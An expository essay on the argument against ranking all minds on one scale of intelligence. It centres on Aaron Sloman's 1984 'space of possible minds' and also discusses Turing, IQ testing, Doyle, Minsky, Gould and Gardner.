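# The Case Against a Single Scale of Intelligence

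## What does it mean to put minds on a single scale?

Some philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that human, animal and artificial minds differ in too many ways for anyone to sort things neatly into thinkers and non-thinkers, or to rank all minds from less intelligent to more. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman made this argument in a 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) begins its survey of possible mind designs from that paper. Two later debates draw on the same idea, one about whether AI is dangerous because possible minds vary so widely, and the other about whether "superhuman" AI means anything if intelligence has no scale.

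Two ordinary questions rest on the assumptions under attack. A yes or no answer to "can machines think?" makes sense only if there is a *dividing line*, a single boundary between things with minds and things without them, like the one between members and non-members of the United Nations. Asking "how intelligent is it?" assumes that intelligence comes in amounts, and therefore that, of any two minds, either one is more intelligent or they are equally intelligent.

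A *single scale* is any ordering that places every mind above, below or level with every other. It can have steps, as army ranks do. Any two soldiers can be compared by rank, though nobody stands halfway between corporal and sergeant. On a *continuum*, minds form a smooth series and differ only in how much they have of one quantity, as baths differ in temperature. So a critic who shows that there are jumps between kinds of mind has refuted the continuum, but may not have refuted the single scale.

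Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call the belief in a single scale the linear model of intelligence. "Linear" here means that minds can be ordered along a line, whatever the speed at which intelligence grows. People who predict an exponential explosion in machine intelligence also rely on the linear model, because they treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow exponentially.

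In practice, people switch between asking how much mind something has and asking whether it has one. *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), a draft filed under the initials of the computer scientist John McCarthy, is headed "How much mind do machines have?", but its opening sentence is about whether machines can think at all.

### Turing's replacement for the yes-or-no question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a question about a game. He reasoned that if the ordinary use of the words fixed their meaning, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries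 to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before.

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning.

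Turing's imitation game only partly removes the dividing line between machines that think and machines that don't. The game measures how often the interrogator is wrong, so a machine can approach the human result by degrees, and no point on the way marks where thinking begins. But people can still treat the human error rate as a pass mark, which draws a new line based on performance in conversation. Turing saw that this line would be the wrong one for minds in general, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection very strong and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Success in the game is therefore some evidence of thinking, but failure doesn't show its absence. Turing remarked that a man who tried to pass for a machine would also fail, because his slow and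 inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once.

Turing continued to describe minds in terms of quantity. To the complaint that machines lack variety of behaviour, he replied that this was just a way of saying that they lack storage capacity, which turns a difference of kind into a difference of quantity. He also compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but above a critical size it grows until the pile is destroyed. He suggested that an idea put to most human minds produces on average less than one idea in reply, while in a few minds it sets off a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely below the critical point, and he asked whether a machine could be above it. The comparison places minds on a continuum of ideas produced per idea received, with a dividing line at one. Turing did not offer it as proof, and described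 such passages as "recitations tending to produce belief".

### The ladder of nature and the intelligence quotient

People ranked living things long before computers existed. In *The History of Animals*, Aristotle described nature as passing gradually from lifeless things through plants to animals, in an "upward scale" on which nobody can say exactly where one kind ends and the next begins. He thought the razor-shell resembled a plant, for example, because it cannot survive removal from its burrow. This was a scale of life. He was more careful about mental qualities. He wrote that some of them differ between humans and animals only in quantity, but that for others, such as knowledge and wisdom, certain animals have a different natural capacity that is merely analogous to the human one. Because an analogous capacity is not a smaller amount of the same thing, it has no obvious place lower on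 the same scale.

Medieval thinkers turned the ladder into the great chain of being, with each kind of creature at a fixed height. Li Shizhen, a sixteenth-century Chinese physician, also ranked animals "from humble to noble", starting with insects and moving through fish, reptiles, birds and beasts to humans. *Before Linnaeus and Darwin* presents his order alongside the European chain. Darwin's theory replaced the chain with a branching tree, on which a living chimpanzee is a relative of humans rather than an earlier stage on the way to them, and no branch is the top. This removes one reason to expect that animals fall into a single order of merit, but they could still be ranked, just as cousins can be ranked by height.

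Researchers who study animal behaviour still disagree about whether to place species on a single scale of intelligence. According to *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, the dominant approach in comparative psychology treats intelligence as a general capacity that varies "quantitatively and continuously" across species. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* recommends comparing specific, measurable abilities instead of ranking species this way, because researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence on which to build a quantitative scale. The article also reviews the psychologist Euan Macphail's claim that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. Strictly speaking, his view still places these animals on a single scale, all at the same point.

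The intelligence quotient, or IQ, extended the ranking to individual humans by giving each person a number. It grew out of the French psychologist Alfred Binet's practical need to find out whether a child brought to him was intellectually behind, which he described in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905). Francis Galton had earlier tried to measure intelligence through sharpness of the senses, as Minton's *Introduction* to Binet's paper (1998) recounts, but Binet set children tasks instead. By 1911, the series he devised with Théodore Simon contained fifty-six tasks and questions for children aged three to thirteen, according to *The Binet-Simon Measuring Scale for Intelligence*, whose author wanted to replace the series with a new instrument.

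The examiner found a child's mental age by comparing the child's performance with what was typical at each age. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing the mental age by the child's actual age. Lewis Terman, at Stanford, multiplied the result by 100. A ten-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old then scores 12 ÷ 10 × 100 = 120. Examiners could now rank any two children by score, even if one did well on the vocabulary tasks and the other on the drawing.

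Binet had a reason to think one scale might be enough, since he wrote that intelligence has a fundamental faculty, judgment, beside which the others seem of little importance. Yet according to New World Encyclopedia's *Alfred Binet*, he had known since early studies of his two daughters that intelligence is too diverse to capture in a simple quantity. Whether human test scores reflect one underlying thing is a statistical question about the general factor, a quantity that accounts for much of the positive correlation among scores on different tests.

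Even a good answer for humans would not carry over to other minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but they deny that this shows human-level general intelligence. In people, skill at these puzzles may go along with a broader set of abilities, but nobody can simply assume that the same correlation holds in a machine built on other principles.

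### Dimensions, architectures and virtual machines

A *dimension* is one respect in which things can differ by degree. Houses differ in floor area, age and distance from the station, and anyone can rank them on each. The difficulty starts when a buyer wants a single ranking that combines all three.

Turing's storage capacity is a clear example of a dimension for machines. He defined it as the base-two logarithm of the number of distinct states a machine can be in. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6, and the computer then working at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000. The measure ranks all such machines without any arbitrary choices, but a buyer can learn almost nothing from it about what a machine will do.

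A system's *architecture* is the parts it uses to process information and the way those parts are connected and controlled. Two offices might each have ten clerks. In one, every letter crosses the manager's desk in the order it arrived. In the other, clerks answer their own letters, and a supervisor can interrupt them when something urgent comes in. Even if the staff and the post are identical, only the second office can drop its routine work for an emergency that arrived last. A faster manager would not give the first office that ability, although enough speed may hide the lack of it.

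Architecture is not the same thing as hardware. If one of two identical laptops runs a chess program and the other runs a spreadsheet, one can play chess and the other can add up expenses. Each is a different *virtual machine*, a machine defined by what its software does, whatever hardware runs it. Running the chess program on another model of laptop would produce the same virtual machine.

Turing's paper describes the principle but doesn't use the term. His example is a wheel with three positions that moves to the next position once a second unless a lever stops it. A lamp lights in one of the positions. A small table can describe this behaviour by giving the next position for each current position and lever setting. A computer that follows the table behaves as the wheel does, without containing a wheel. Given enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, a digital computer can mimic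 any machine that moves between distinct states in this way. Turing concluded that all digital computers are "in a sense equivalent".

This equivalence covers only what computers could do with the right program and enough memory. Two equivalent computers may at this moment differ as much as a chess program and a spreadsheet. If minds are virtual machines, comparing brains or chips by size or speed can miss important differences. Sloman (2002) argued in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* that our everyday concepts of mind rest on unstated assumptions about architecture and are cluster concepts, which bundle several features under one word.

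### Three claims that are easy to run together

With these terms, we can separate three claims that people often treat as one. The variety claim is that minds differ in many ways. The architecture claim is that these differences come from how minds are built. The no-ranking claim is that minds cannot all be ranked on a single scale.

Few people would dispute the variety claim. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, while machines struggle to interpret everyday scenes that any adult understands at a glance. The architecture claim goes further, and it can be false where the variety claim is true. For example, two people with much the same kind of brain will differ greatly if one spends twenty years on the violin and the other on contract law. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count learned habits and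 cultural practices, alongside architecture, among the things that make a mind familiar or strange to us.

Minds could differ in many respects, or work on different principles, and still be ranked. Decathletes differ in ten events, and a points table combines their results into one total that ranks them. Engineers rank diesel and electric motors by power, although the two work on different principles. If minds can't be ranked, however, they must differ in more than one respect, because if they differed in only one, they could be ranked by how much of it they had. Someone who accepts that minds vary and wants to reject the single scale still needs an argument that minds can't be ranked.

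Chilson and Schwitzgebel try to construct a single scale. They imagine sorting all cognitive work into types of task, giving each type a weight, scoring a system on every type and combining the scores. The system might score 3.56. Another choice of types and weights, about as plausible, would give a very different figure, and nothing would show which was right. They add that abilities in different areas are only weakly correlated, so a single figure also loses a lot of information. The decathlon's scoring table could also be weighted differently, but a federation sets the weights and the athletes accept them, whereas no one has the authority to set weights for minds.

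The argument depends on two premises of different kinds. One concerns how strongly abilities go together, which researchers can measure, at least in humans. The other, that no set of weights is correct, is a philosophical thesis about what intelligence is. Someone with a single purpose, such as choosing a system for a job, may still have good weights for it. Even if both premises are true, it follows only that any overall scale would be arbitrary, not that no two minds can be compared. If one mind is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, a relation known as dominance, no choice of weights can reverse their order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also allow that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

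## Why did Aaron Sloman reject both a dividing line and a continuum?

Six years before the 1984 paper, Sloman (1978) wrote a book, *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, about virtual machines and what they mean for biology, psychology and philosophy. He taught at Sussex and then at Birmingham. Wyatt, Petters and Hogg, who edited a book of essays in his honour, credit him with laying the foundations for AI and cognitive science research and teaching at both universities.

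### The argument of the 1984 paper

Sloman's *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984) starts from undisputed differences. Adults differ from one another and from infants, people from different cultures think differently, humans differ from other animals, and computers differ from all of these and, depending on the programs they run, from one another. Sloman called people, animals and computers "behaving systems", a term that applies to a mouse, a philosopher and a heating controller whether or not they have minds.

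Sloman objected that when people try to draw a line through this variety, with the minds on one side, they end up disputing where to put it. One person draws it around the human species, another around creatures with language, and another around everything that feels pain. Each can point to a real difference between the things inside and outside the line, but none can show why that difference should be the one that counts. Evidence often doesn't settle the dispute. If a foetus winces, some people will take this as proof that it feels pain and is therefore conscious, while others will call it a physiological reaction. A better recording of the wince wouldn't resolve this, because they disagree about what a wince is evidence of.

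Disagreement alone doesn't prove that there is no boundary. Eighteenth-century chemists disagreed about what happens when something burns, and one side was right. But they could weigh what was left after the fire, and both sides accepted that the weights mattered. Sloman's objection is strongest where nobody can name a comparable test. Even there, it is a reason to think that looking for a boundary is unproductive, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

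Sloman also rejected the idea that mind comes in degrees, with a mouse having a little, a chimpanzee more and a human more still. If computation explains how minds work, then minds differ in their mechanisms, and there is usually no gradual transition from one computational mechanism to another. For example, a program either has an instruction that sends it back to repeat an earlier step or it doesn't. A structural difference like this, with no intermediate degrees, is a discontinuity. Sloman thought the space of possible minds contained many discontinuities and had "not two but many extremes", whereas a line from mindless to fully minded would have only two.

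Sloman's argument against the continuum therefore depends on the assumption that minds are computational. Someone who thinks minds depend on something else can accept everything he believed about programs and still hold that mind comes in degrees. Yampolskiy makes the same assumption more bluntly, equating all minds with software at the outset.

### What Sloman wanted people to study

Sloman wanted researchers to stop sorting the world into minds and non-minds and to examine the similarities and differences between systems in detail. He divided this work into two levels, neither of which required deciding whether a particular system has a mind. At the descriptive level, researchers would survey what different systems can do. They might record that a dog can learn the name of a toy and fetch it the next day, or that a pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers but never learns anything.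 They would then try to explain these abilities and limits by looking at the virtual machines inside the systems. The calculator, for example, never learns because its procedures are fixed and nothing in it can write new ones.

Yampolskiy lists fifteen properties by which Sloman divided up the space. One, the complexity of stored instructions, sounds like a quantity, but nearly all the others are contrasts between two ways of building a system. For example, some systems act on a goal as soon as they have it, while others can postpone it. Some have only motives, while others also have meta-motives, or motives about their own motives. A smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to stop wanting it has both. The list also separates quantitative systems from structural ones. The level of water in a tank can only rise or fall, whereas a speaker can arrange the same words to say "the dog bit the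 man" or "the man bit the dog".

### A thermostat, a bacterium and a hospital robot

Three simple systems illustrate differences of structure. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the setting on a dial. If the room is at 17 degrees and the dial at 20, the heating comes on. An engineer can greatly improve it by making it sensitive to a hundredth of a degree, having it check the room a thousand times a second, or connecting it to forty rooms, but each improvement only gives it more of something it already had.

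The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random new direction. While it swims, its chemistry registers whether the concentration of a nutrient is higher than it was a few seconds ago. If it is, the next tumble comes later, so the bacterium drifts towards food although it cannot steer. Unlike the simple thermostat, it keeps a trace of the past to compare with the present. When one nutrient lies to the left and another to the right, both affect the same internal signal, which sets the rate of tumbling, and the bacterium drifts towards the nutrient with the stronger effect.

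Suppose a program runs a delivery robot in a hospital and keeps its goals as a list of records: take this blood sample to the laboratory by noon, keep the battery above 20 per cent, leave the corridor clear for beds. One part of the program can read two of these records, work out that the robot can't charge its battery and also reach the laboratory in time, and postpone the charging. Another part reviews the past week, finds that the robot has started to tidy the storeroom nine times and never finished, and deletes that goal.

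Improving the abilities the bacterium already has would not turn it into the robot. Even if it moved twice as fast, had a hundred kinds of chemical sensor and remembered things for a week instead of seconds, it would still have no internal representation of "find sugar" as one goal among several that another part of it could inspect, postpone or delete. The robot's program does represent its goals this way.

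This example does not show that the robot has a mind, or more of a mind than *E. coli*. The robot can't feed itself, while *E. coli* can copy itself in about twenty minutes under good conditions.

### Jumps do not rule out a ranking

Minds with jumps between them could still form a ladder, as army ranks do. The three systems suggest one, with systems that have no stored goals at the bottom, then systems that can compare their goals, then systems that can revise their goals in the light of a further goal.

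A ladder like this is possible only if anything on a higher rung also has whatever the things below it have. Several of the contrasts on Sloman's list don't meet this condition. A machine that does one thing at a time and a machine that does many things at once differ in structure, but neither is obviously higher. A chess program can weigh alternatives and a bacterium can't, but only the bacterium can move about. To rank one above the other, someone would have to decide how much moving about is worth compared with weighing alternatives.

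The discontinuity doesn't make that decision hard. A flat either has a balcony or doesn't, and buyers still put a price on balconies. People can trade yes-or-no features against one another as easily as they trade floor area against rent, provided they know what they want. So an argument from Sloman's premises to the conclusion that minds have no single ranking has to rely on something other than discontinuity.

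His remark about many extremes is more promising, because a line has at most two ends. But minds could lie at many extremes and still be ranked by a single measure, as decathletes are ranked by total points. The argument lacks a reason to think that no such measure is better justified than the others. Sloman supplied one in the 1990s, when he began to compare the designs of minds with the demands they have to meet.

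### Design space and niche space

Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, described a design space, which contains the possible designs for behaving systems, and a niche space, which contains the possible sets of requirements a design might have to satisfy. A requirement might be being able to run with the herd soon after birth, or landing an airliner in fog using a computer of a certain weight. Evaluating a design means comparing it with a niche. Sloman expected that the comparison would usually produce a set of trade-offs along several dimensions, such as speed, running costs, precision and adaptability, and seldom a yes or a no.

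On this view the imitation game is one small niche. Sloman pointed out that a machine could excel at the Turing test and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely or control a robot's movements. Different criteria suit different scientific and engineering goals, and he wrote that "arguing about which performance criterion is correct is just silly".

Even for a single ability, a ranking can depend on when the ability is measured. Some newborn mammals can walk, find their mother's nipple and run with the herd shortly after birth. Of these, a newborn human can only feed, and only with help. Any test of performance in the first week would rank the human last. Sloman therefore distinguished a system's power at a particular time from its potential to become more powerful by learning and by changing its own architecture.

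The idea of a niche supplies the premise that the case against a single scale lacked in 1984. If a design is good only relative to a set of requirements, then the same two designs can rank differently under different requirements, and no single ranking is the correct one. A defender of the single scale could propose averaging over all niches, but there is no natural way to decide how much each niche counts. Landing an airliner, for example, could count as one niche or as a thousand, one for each kind of weather and runway. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ran into the same difficulty when they tried to weight types of cognitive task.

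A more serious reply is that success in a niche is different from intelligence. Bacteria are very successful, but few people would call them intelligent. Sloman cites the diversity of life on earth as evidence that many architectures can succeed. That diversity does show that no design is best for every way of living, but it doesn't show that designs can't be ranked by intelligence. Moles and eagles both succeed, and we can still rank animals by eyesight.

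Sloman's answer has to be that intelligence is itself a collection of different things, and he did hold this. He listed internal abilities such as interpreting sensory data, comparing motives, making plans, detecting inconsistencies and inventing new concepts, and argued that different agents may have different subsets of them. He found enormous diversity even among humans, and named Newton, Mozart and savants as extreme cases. But extreme cases can't settle how the abilities are related in most people, and the 1996 paper has little to persuade someone who thinks that planning, inventing concepts and the rest all draw on one underlying capacity.

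### Smooth changes and jumps

Sloman's later work also allows for gradual change, though his 1984 argument can give the impression that everything about minds comes in jumps. He described trajectories through design space, or ways one design can turn into another. Some are continuous, as when a system gets steadily faster, while others cross discontinuities.

One of his examples comes from logic. Propositional logic treats a statement such as "Rex barks" as a single unit. A system limited to propositional logic can store "Rex barks", "Fido barks" and as many similar statements as its memory allows, but no list of them can express "every dog barks", which also covers dogs that nobody has listed. Predicate logic can express it because it has a symbol for "every".

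Some transformations can happen within a single individual. Frogspawn becomes a tadpole and then a frog, and a helpless infant may become a quantum physicist. Others take many generations or, for an artefact, a major redesign. Sloman suspected that no change in environment could make a frog's egg grow into a giraffe.

Gradual evolution does not establish a continuum of designs. Every animal closely resembles its parents, so a chain of small differences connects a bacterium-like ancestor to a human. But these differences are still discrete, since genes change by whole letters, and a new mechanism can first appear in a crude form that hardly affects the animal's behaviour. The designs at the two ends of the chain may therefore differ in structure, even though no parent and child were far apart.

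Evolution also changes the standard of evaluation. Because organisms are part of one another's environment, a change in the design of one species changes the requirements on others. When foxes get faster, the rabbit's niche changes even if rabbits stay the same. Sloman (1998), in *The "Semantics" of Evolution*, tried to bring together the work of software engineers, AI designers and developers of evolutionary computing in one overview of such changes and their trade-offs. In *Interacting Trajectories in Design Space and Niche Space*, Sloman (2000) considered many species changing at once. He saw no general answer to whether a given change makes a species fitter, because the new variant will be better in some respects and worse in others.

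### Three kinds of control

Sloman's fullest illustration of a jump is his sketch of the human mind. He distinguished reactive, deliberative and meta-management systems and guessed that they evolved at different times.

In a reactive system, each response happens as soon as its triggering conditions are met, unless another reaction blocks it. Sloman thought insects, and perhaps deer, might be like this. Such a system can do many things at once because each response has its own circuit, but it cannot represent several possible actions, compare them and choose one before acting.

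A deliberative system can build candidate plans in a temporary memory, compare them there and throw most of them away before acting. If an animal has to make K choices in a row, with N options each time, there are about N to the power K possible sequences. With five options and ten choices, that is 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. An animal that tried them out in the world would run out of time, and some of the sequences would kill it. Sloman sees the temporary memory for things that don't exist yet as the core difference between reactive and deliberative systems.

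Meta-management monitors deliberation. It can detect that the system has spent too long on a problem it can't solve, or that pursuing one goal keeps interfering with another, and it can change how the system deliberates. Sloman conjectured that many animals deliberate without it. He thought meta-management would not require an endless series of further managers, as long as the self-monitoring mechanisms can also monitor themselves.

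Each step from reaction to deliberation to meta-management brings drawbacks, even though the sequence looks like a ladder. A deliberative system can become overloaded because it uses one general facility for many different tasks, while reactive circuits don't compete with one another. Sloman and his colleagues proposed that a deliberative system needs an attention filter to stop new motives from interrupting urgent, important and difficult work. They interpreted some emotional states as disturbances in such a system. Humans partly avoid overload through practice. A learner driver has to think about the clutch, but after a year the skill has moved to the reactive system and the driver can plan dinner at the same time.

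Meta-management can't observe everything, and it may have to work from simplified and sometimes misleading information about the processes below it, "not unlike senior management in a large organisation". Some AI researchers hoped to build agents with all the strengths of humans and none of the limitations, but Sloman thought this might be impossible if the mechanisms that produce the strengths make some of the limitations inevitable. If he is right, a design with all three kinds of control has added limitations as well as added strengths compared with a reactive design, and which is better depends on the niche. He wrote that a reactive system's inflexibility is of no concern if the system is well matched to its niche.

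Sloman called this sketch speculation, prompted by facts about human abilities, ideas about evolution and the shortcomings of existing AI. He admitted that his group's working programs lagged far behind the theory and that he had not set out a complete architecture. The sketch is good evidence that researchers can describe structural differences between minds precisely enough to argue about them, but much weaker evidence that human and animal brains actually divide up in this way.

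He also raised a deeper difficulty. Researchers who use artificial evolution to breed neural networks for controlling robots sometimes get networks that work but that nobody can understand. If most complex minds are like that, it may be impossible to survey their mechanisms and check whether the minds differ by clear jumps. The connections in such a network also vary smoothly in strength, so at that level of description the continuum looks right.

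Sloman replied that an unintelligible system may have important higher-level features, which researchers could discover if they developed the right concepts. Ordinary computers are an encouraging precedent, since their voltages vary smoothly while their programs change by whole instructions. But some brains or networks may not have such a neat higher level. Whether there are discontinuities between two minds may therefore depend on the level of description, and Sloman's argument works only at levels that describe separate parts and what they do.

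### Mental words as bundles

In his 2002 paper on architecture-based conceptions of mind, Sloman argued that cluster concepts such as "conscious" and "intelligent" are indeterminate, and that people can make them more precise in different ways for different purposes.

This indeterminacy differs from ordinary vagueness. "Bald" is vague because nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to qualify, but it involves only one quantity, so one could still rank men from least to most bald. "Conscious" covers several things: being awake, reacting to the surroundings, feeling pain, remembering what happened, and being able to report one's own thoughts. These usually occur together in a healthy adult, so using one word for them causes no trouble. In a sleepwalker, a bee or a computer program, some may be present without the others. "Mind" also covers several features, so a continuum doesn't suit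 it as it suits "bald". Asking how much mind something has is as unclear as asking whether it has one, until the speaker says which features matter.

People with a definite purpose can often say what they mean by "conscious". An anaesthetist wants to know whether a patient will feel the operation or remember it. A court may want to know whether a defendant was in control of his actions while sleepwalking. Each can define the word more precisely in a different way, but neither has discovered what it really means.

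There is a precedent in physics. Everyone can recognise when two events in front of them happen at the same time, and people assumed that "at the same time" must have a definite meaning for any two events anywhere. Einstein showed that whether distant events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving. The familiar cases, though clear, had not given the phrase a definite meaning for every pair of events.

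Many philosophers would grant that "conscious" is a bundle and still insist that there is a plain fact about whether a wincing foetus is in pain, however people use the word. Sloman had little patience with this kind of argument. He thought the vast majority of writing on consciousness, even by distinguished scientists, was of dubious value because the writers had no theory of an architecture that could support the concepts they used. This complaint about method doesn't show that there is no plain fact, and those who believe in one can say that a theory of the architecture would help them find it. In a later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman said he had been arguing for three decades that researchers should study many kinds of minds, natural and artificial, not only those of adult humans.

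### Who read the paper?

Sloman thought his 1984 paper had been largely ignored, but the science writer Philip Ball disagreed. Both views have some support. Yampolskiy opened his 2014 survey with the paper. In *Possible Minds* (2015), a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, Bach referred students to Sloman for criteria for understanding minds and asked which functions of the human mind could be different in another kind of mind. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), a talk whose title comes from Sloman, the AI researcher Shanahan credited him with a "great phrase" and extended it to extraterrestrial intelligence and to forms of life that could have evolved but never did. These examples all date from thirty years or more after publication, so they don't show that anyone paid attention to the paper in the 1980s.

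Some writers use Sloman's phrase "space of possible minds" without following his argument. Yampolskiy accurately summarises Sloman's rejection of both the dichotomy and the continuum, but later in the same paper he speculates that consciousness is a continuous property that increases with a system's degree of general intelligence. Shanahan praises the idea of a space, then asks about things that have "a sufficiently high level of intelligence".

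## Who else in the 1980s attacked or defended a single scale?

Two years before Sloman's paper, Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a science of all possible minds in *The Foundations of Psychology* (1982). He complained that psychologists, economists and moral philosophers all relied on a notion of mind that none of them could define. He suspected that few people shared his idea of the subject, "if others hold it at all". Other writers of the decade attacked the single scale for different reasons, while others kept ranking minds or looked for one design behind them all.

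### Sorting minds by how they are organised

Doyle defines a psychology as a specification of how an agent is structured and how it behaves, and a mind as what exists when some agent realises that specification. By this definition a vending machine is a mind, because it takes coins, keeps a running total and releases a drink when the total reaches the price. Doyle did draw a line between minds and other things, but he counted such simple machines as minds that nobody could use the line to settle an argument about whether computers think.

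*What is Rational Psychology?* (Doyle, 1983) names its subject after rational mechanics, the mathematical study of motion that goes back to Newton. "Rational" describes the method, reasoning instead of experiment, so the minds studied can be irrational. Doyle wanted to classify minds the way mathematicians classify groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone.

Doyle wanted to put two minds in the same class only if they were isomorphic, so that a researcher could predict a mind's detailed properties from its class. Mathematicians call two groups isomorphic if their operations can be paired off so that combinations match as well. For example, someone can turn a four-position dial by zero, one, two or three clicks, and can flip neither of two light switches, the left, the right or both. Each system has four operations, but they are not isomorphic, because it takes four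 single clicks to return the dial to its starting position, whereas doing any flip twice restores the switches. Counting the operations does not show this difference, and a single score for each mind would lose the same kind of information.

Doyle also described looser relations. For example, one person's psychology is a more detailed version of a general human psychology. These relations could order some pairs of minds and not others, but Doyle did not draw that conclusion, and he took no position on whether intelligence has a single scale. When people asked for his thesis, he replied that they had mistaken classification for a philosophical proposal, and asked what the thesis of a well-known algebra textbook was.

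Doyle and Sloman differ mainly in scope. Sloman's case against the continuum assumes that minds are computational. Doyle refused to limit the subject to what computers can do, or even to what physics allows. He thought the known limits on computation might be an accident of our universe, like the limit on the weights people can lift, and he called it chauvinism to exclude the minds of other universes. Sloman's point about jumps between programs therefore does not apply to every mind that Doyle wanted to study. Doyle did not get as far as a classification. He conceded in 1983 that researchers had yet to discover most of the mathematics they would need, and his 1991 revision of *The Foundations of Psychology* renamed the field from cognitive science to rational psychology but kept the definition.

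Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose writings Doyle acknowledged, was more specific about mechanisms. He had earlier proposed that a machine is intelligent if its task would require intelligence in a person. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, pointed out that people use intelligence to do arithmetic, so by this test machines became intelligent with the first arithmetic package, which they thought absurd. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky instead described a mind as a large collection of small processes, called agents, none of them intelligent. To build a tower of blocks, a child needs one agent that finds a block, one that grasps it and one that puts it on top, and these rely on others that see and move. The agent in charge of building only selects which of them to switch on.

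Minsky used this picture to explain an experiment by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. If someone pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one, a young child will say there is now more water, while an older child knows that the amount is the same. On Minsky's account, the younger child relies on an agent that detects height. The older child also has an agent that detects thinness, and because the two conflict, both lose influence. The decision passes to agents that keep track of what happened, and nobody added any water. The child has improved by gaining a new layer of management that reorganises what it already had, not by getting more of some general quantity.

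Minsky explained why intelligence need not be one ingredient, which is close to Sloman's view that structure matters more than amount. Like Sloman's discontinuities, Minsky's explanation does not rule out a ranking, and it leaves open whether someone could sensibly score the results.

### Ranking people by test scores

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, attacked the ranking of people in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He traced it from nineteenth-century skull measurement to the IQ test, and blamed the habits of treating an abstraction as a thing and arranging complicated variation in a single ascending series. His main statistical target was the general factor, which the British psychologist Charles Spearman had proposed in 1904 because pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others.

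Factor analysis replaces a table of correlations with a few underlying quantities, called factors. Suppose vocabulary and reading scores correlate at 0.65, as do arithmetic and geometry scores, and either verbal test correlates with either mathematical one at 0.33. One analyst explains the table with a general factor, on which every test has a weight of 0.7, and a second factor, on which the verbal tests have a weight of +0.4 and the mathematical tests −0.4. Multiplying two tests' weights on each factor and adding the products gives their correlation, which is 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 for two verbal tests and 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33 for a verbal and a mathematical test.

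A different analyst could replace the general factor with a verbal factor and a mathematical factor. Verbal tests have a weight of 0.78 on the verbal factor and 0.21 on the mathematical factor, and mathematical tests have the reverse. These weights also give correlations of 0.65 between tests of the same kind and 0.33 between verbal and mathematical tests. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone preferred solutions like this one, with several separate abilities. Gould concluded that the general factor is not a thing in the head, because an analyst can remove it by choosing different axes.

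But changing the axes does not change the 0.33 correlation, and pupils who read well still tend to be good at geometry. An analyst who drops the general factor has to account for this either by giving the mathematical tests some weight on the verbal factor or by letting the verbal and mathematical factors correlate. If the factors correlate, the general factor returns as whatever they have in common. Gould knew this, but he answered that a correlation does not show what causes it. He noted that over ten years his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies had all gone up, so a factor analysis would find one strong factor. He was right that the statistics alone cannot prove that intelligence is a single property of the brain, but they also cannot prove that test scores rise together by accident. Later researchers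 have gathered far more data on why the scores rise together.

Gould was writing about people, who presumably share much the same architecture, so either he or Sloman could be right even if the other was wrong. But if Gould is right that humans can't be ranked on a single scale, then neither can all minds, because a scale for all minds would have to rank humans too.

Howard Gardner, a psychologist also at Harvard, went further than Gould and tried to identify the separate abilities. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he defined an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or make things that some culture values, and proposed seven: linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily, and two personal ones, for understanding oneself and other people. He used eight criteria to choose them. Brain damage should be able to destroy or spare the ability independently of other abilities, and some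 prodigies or savants should excel in it. The ability should have a core operation, such as sensitivity to pitch in music, its own path from novice to expert, and a plausible evolutionary history. Gardner also looked for support from laboratory experiments and test scores, and for a set of symbols to express the ability, such as musical notation.

Gardner did not require a candidate intelligence to meet all eight of his criteria, and he admitted that choosing among candidates was more like an artistic judgement than a scientific one. Another psychologist could apply the same criteria and get five intelligences or twelve. Gardner later added one for recognising plants and animals.

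Brain injury seems to be Gardner's strongest evidence, but a case Michie and Johnston described shows how easily researchers can misread it. People with one form of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, leave out small grammatical words such as "the" and "by" when they speak. Because they seemed to follow what others said, researchers at first thought that only their speech had suffered. But they had also lost the ability to use grammar when listening, and were guessing the meaning from the nouns and verbs. Michie and Johnston took this as evidence that the brain has "special boxes" for particular jobs. That supports Gardner's general idea, but a box for small grammatical words is much narrower than a linguistic intelligence.

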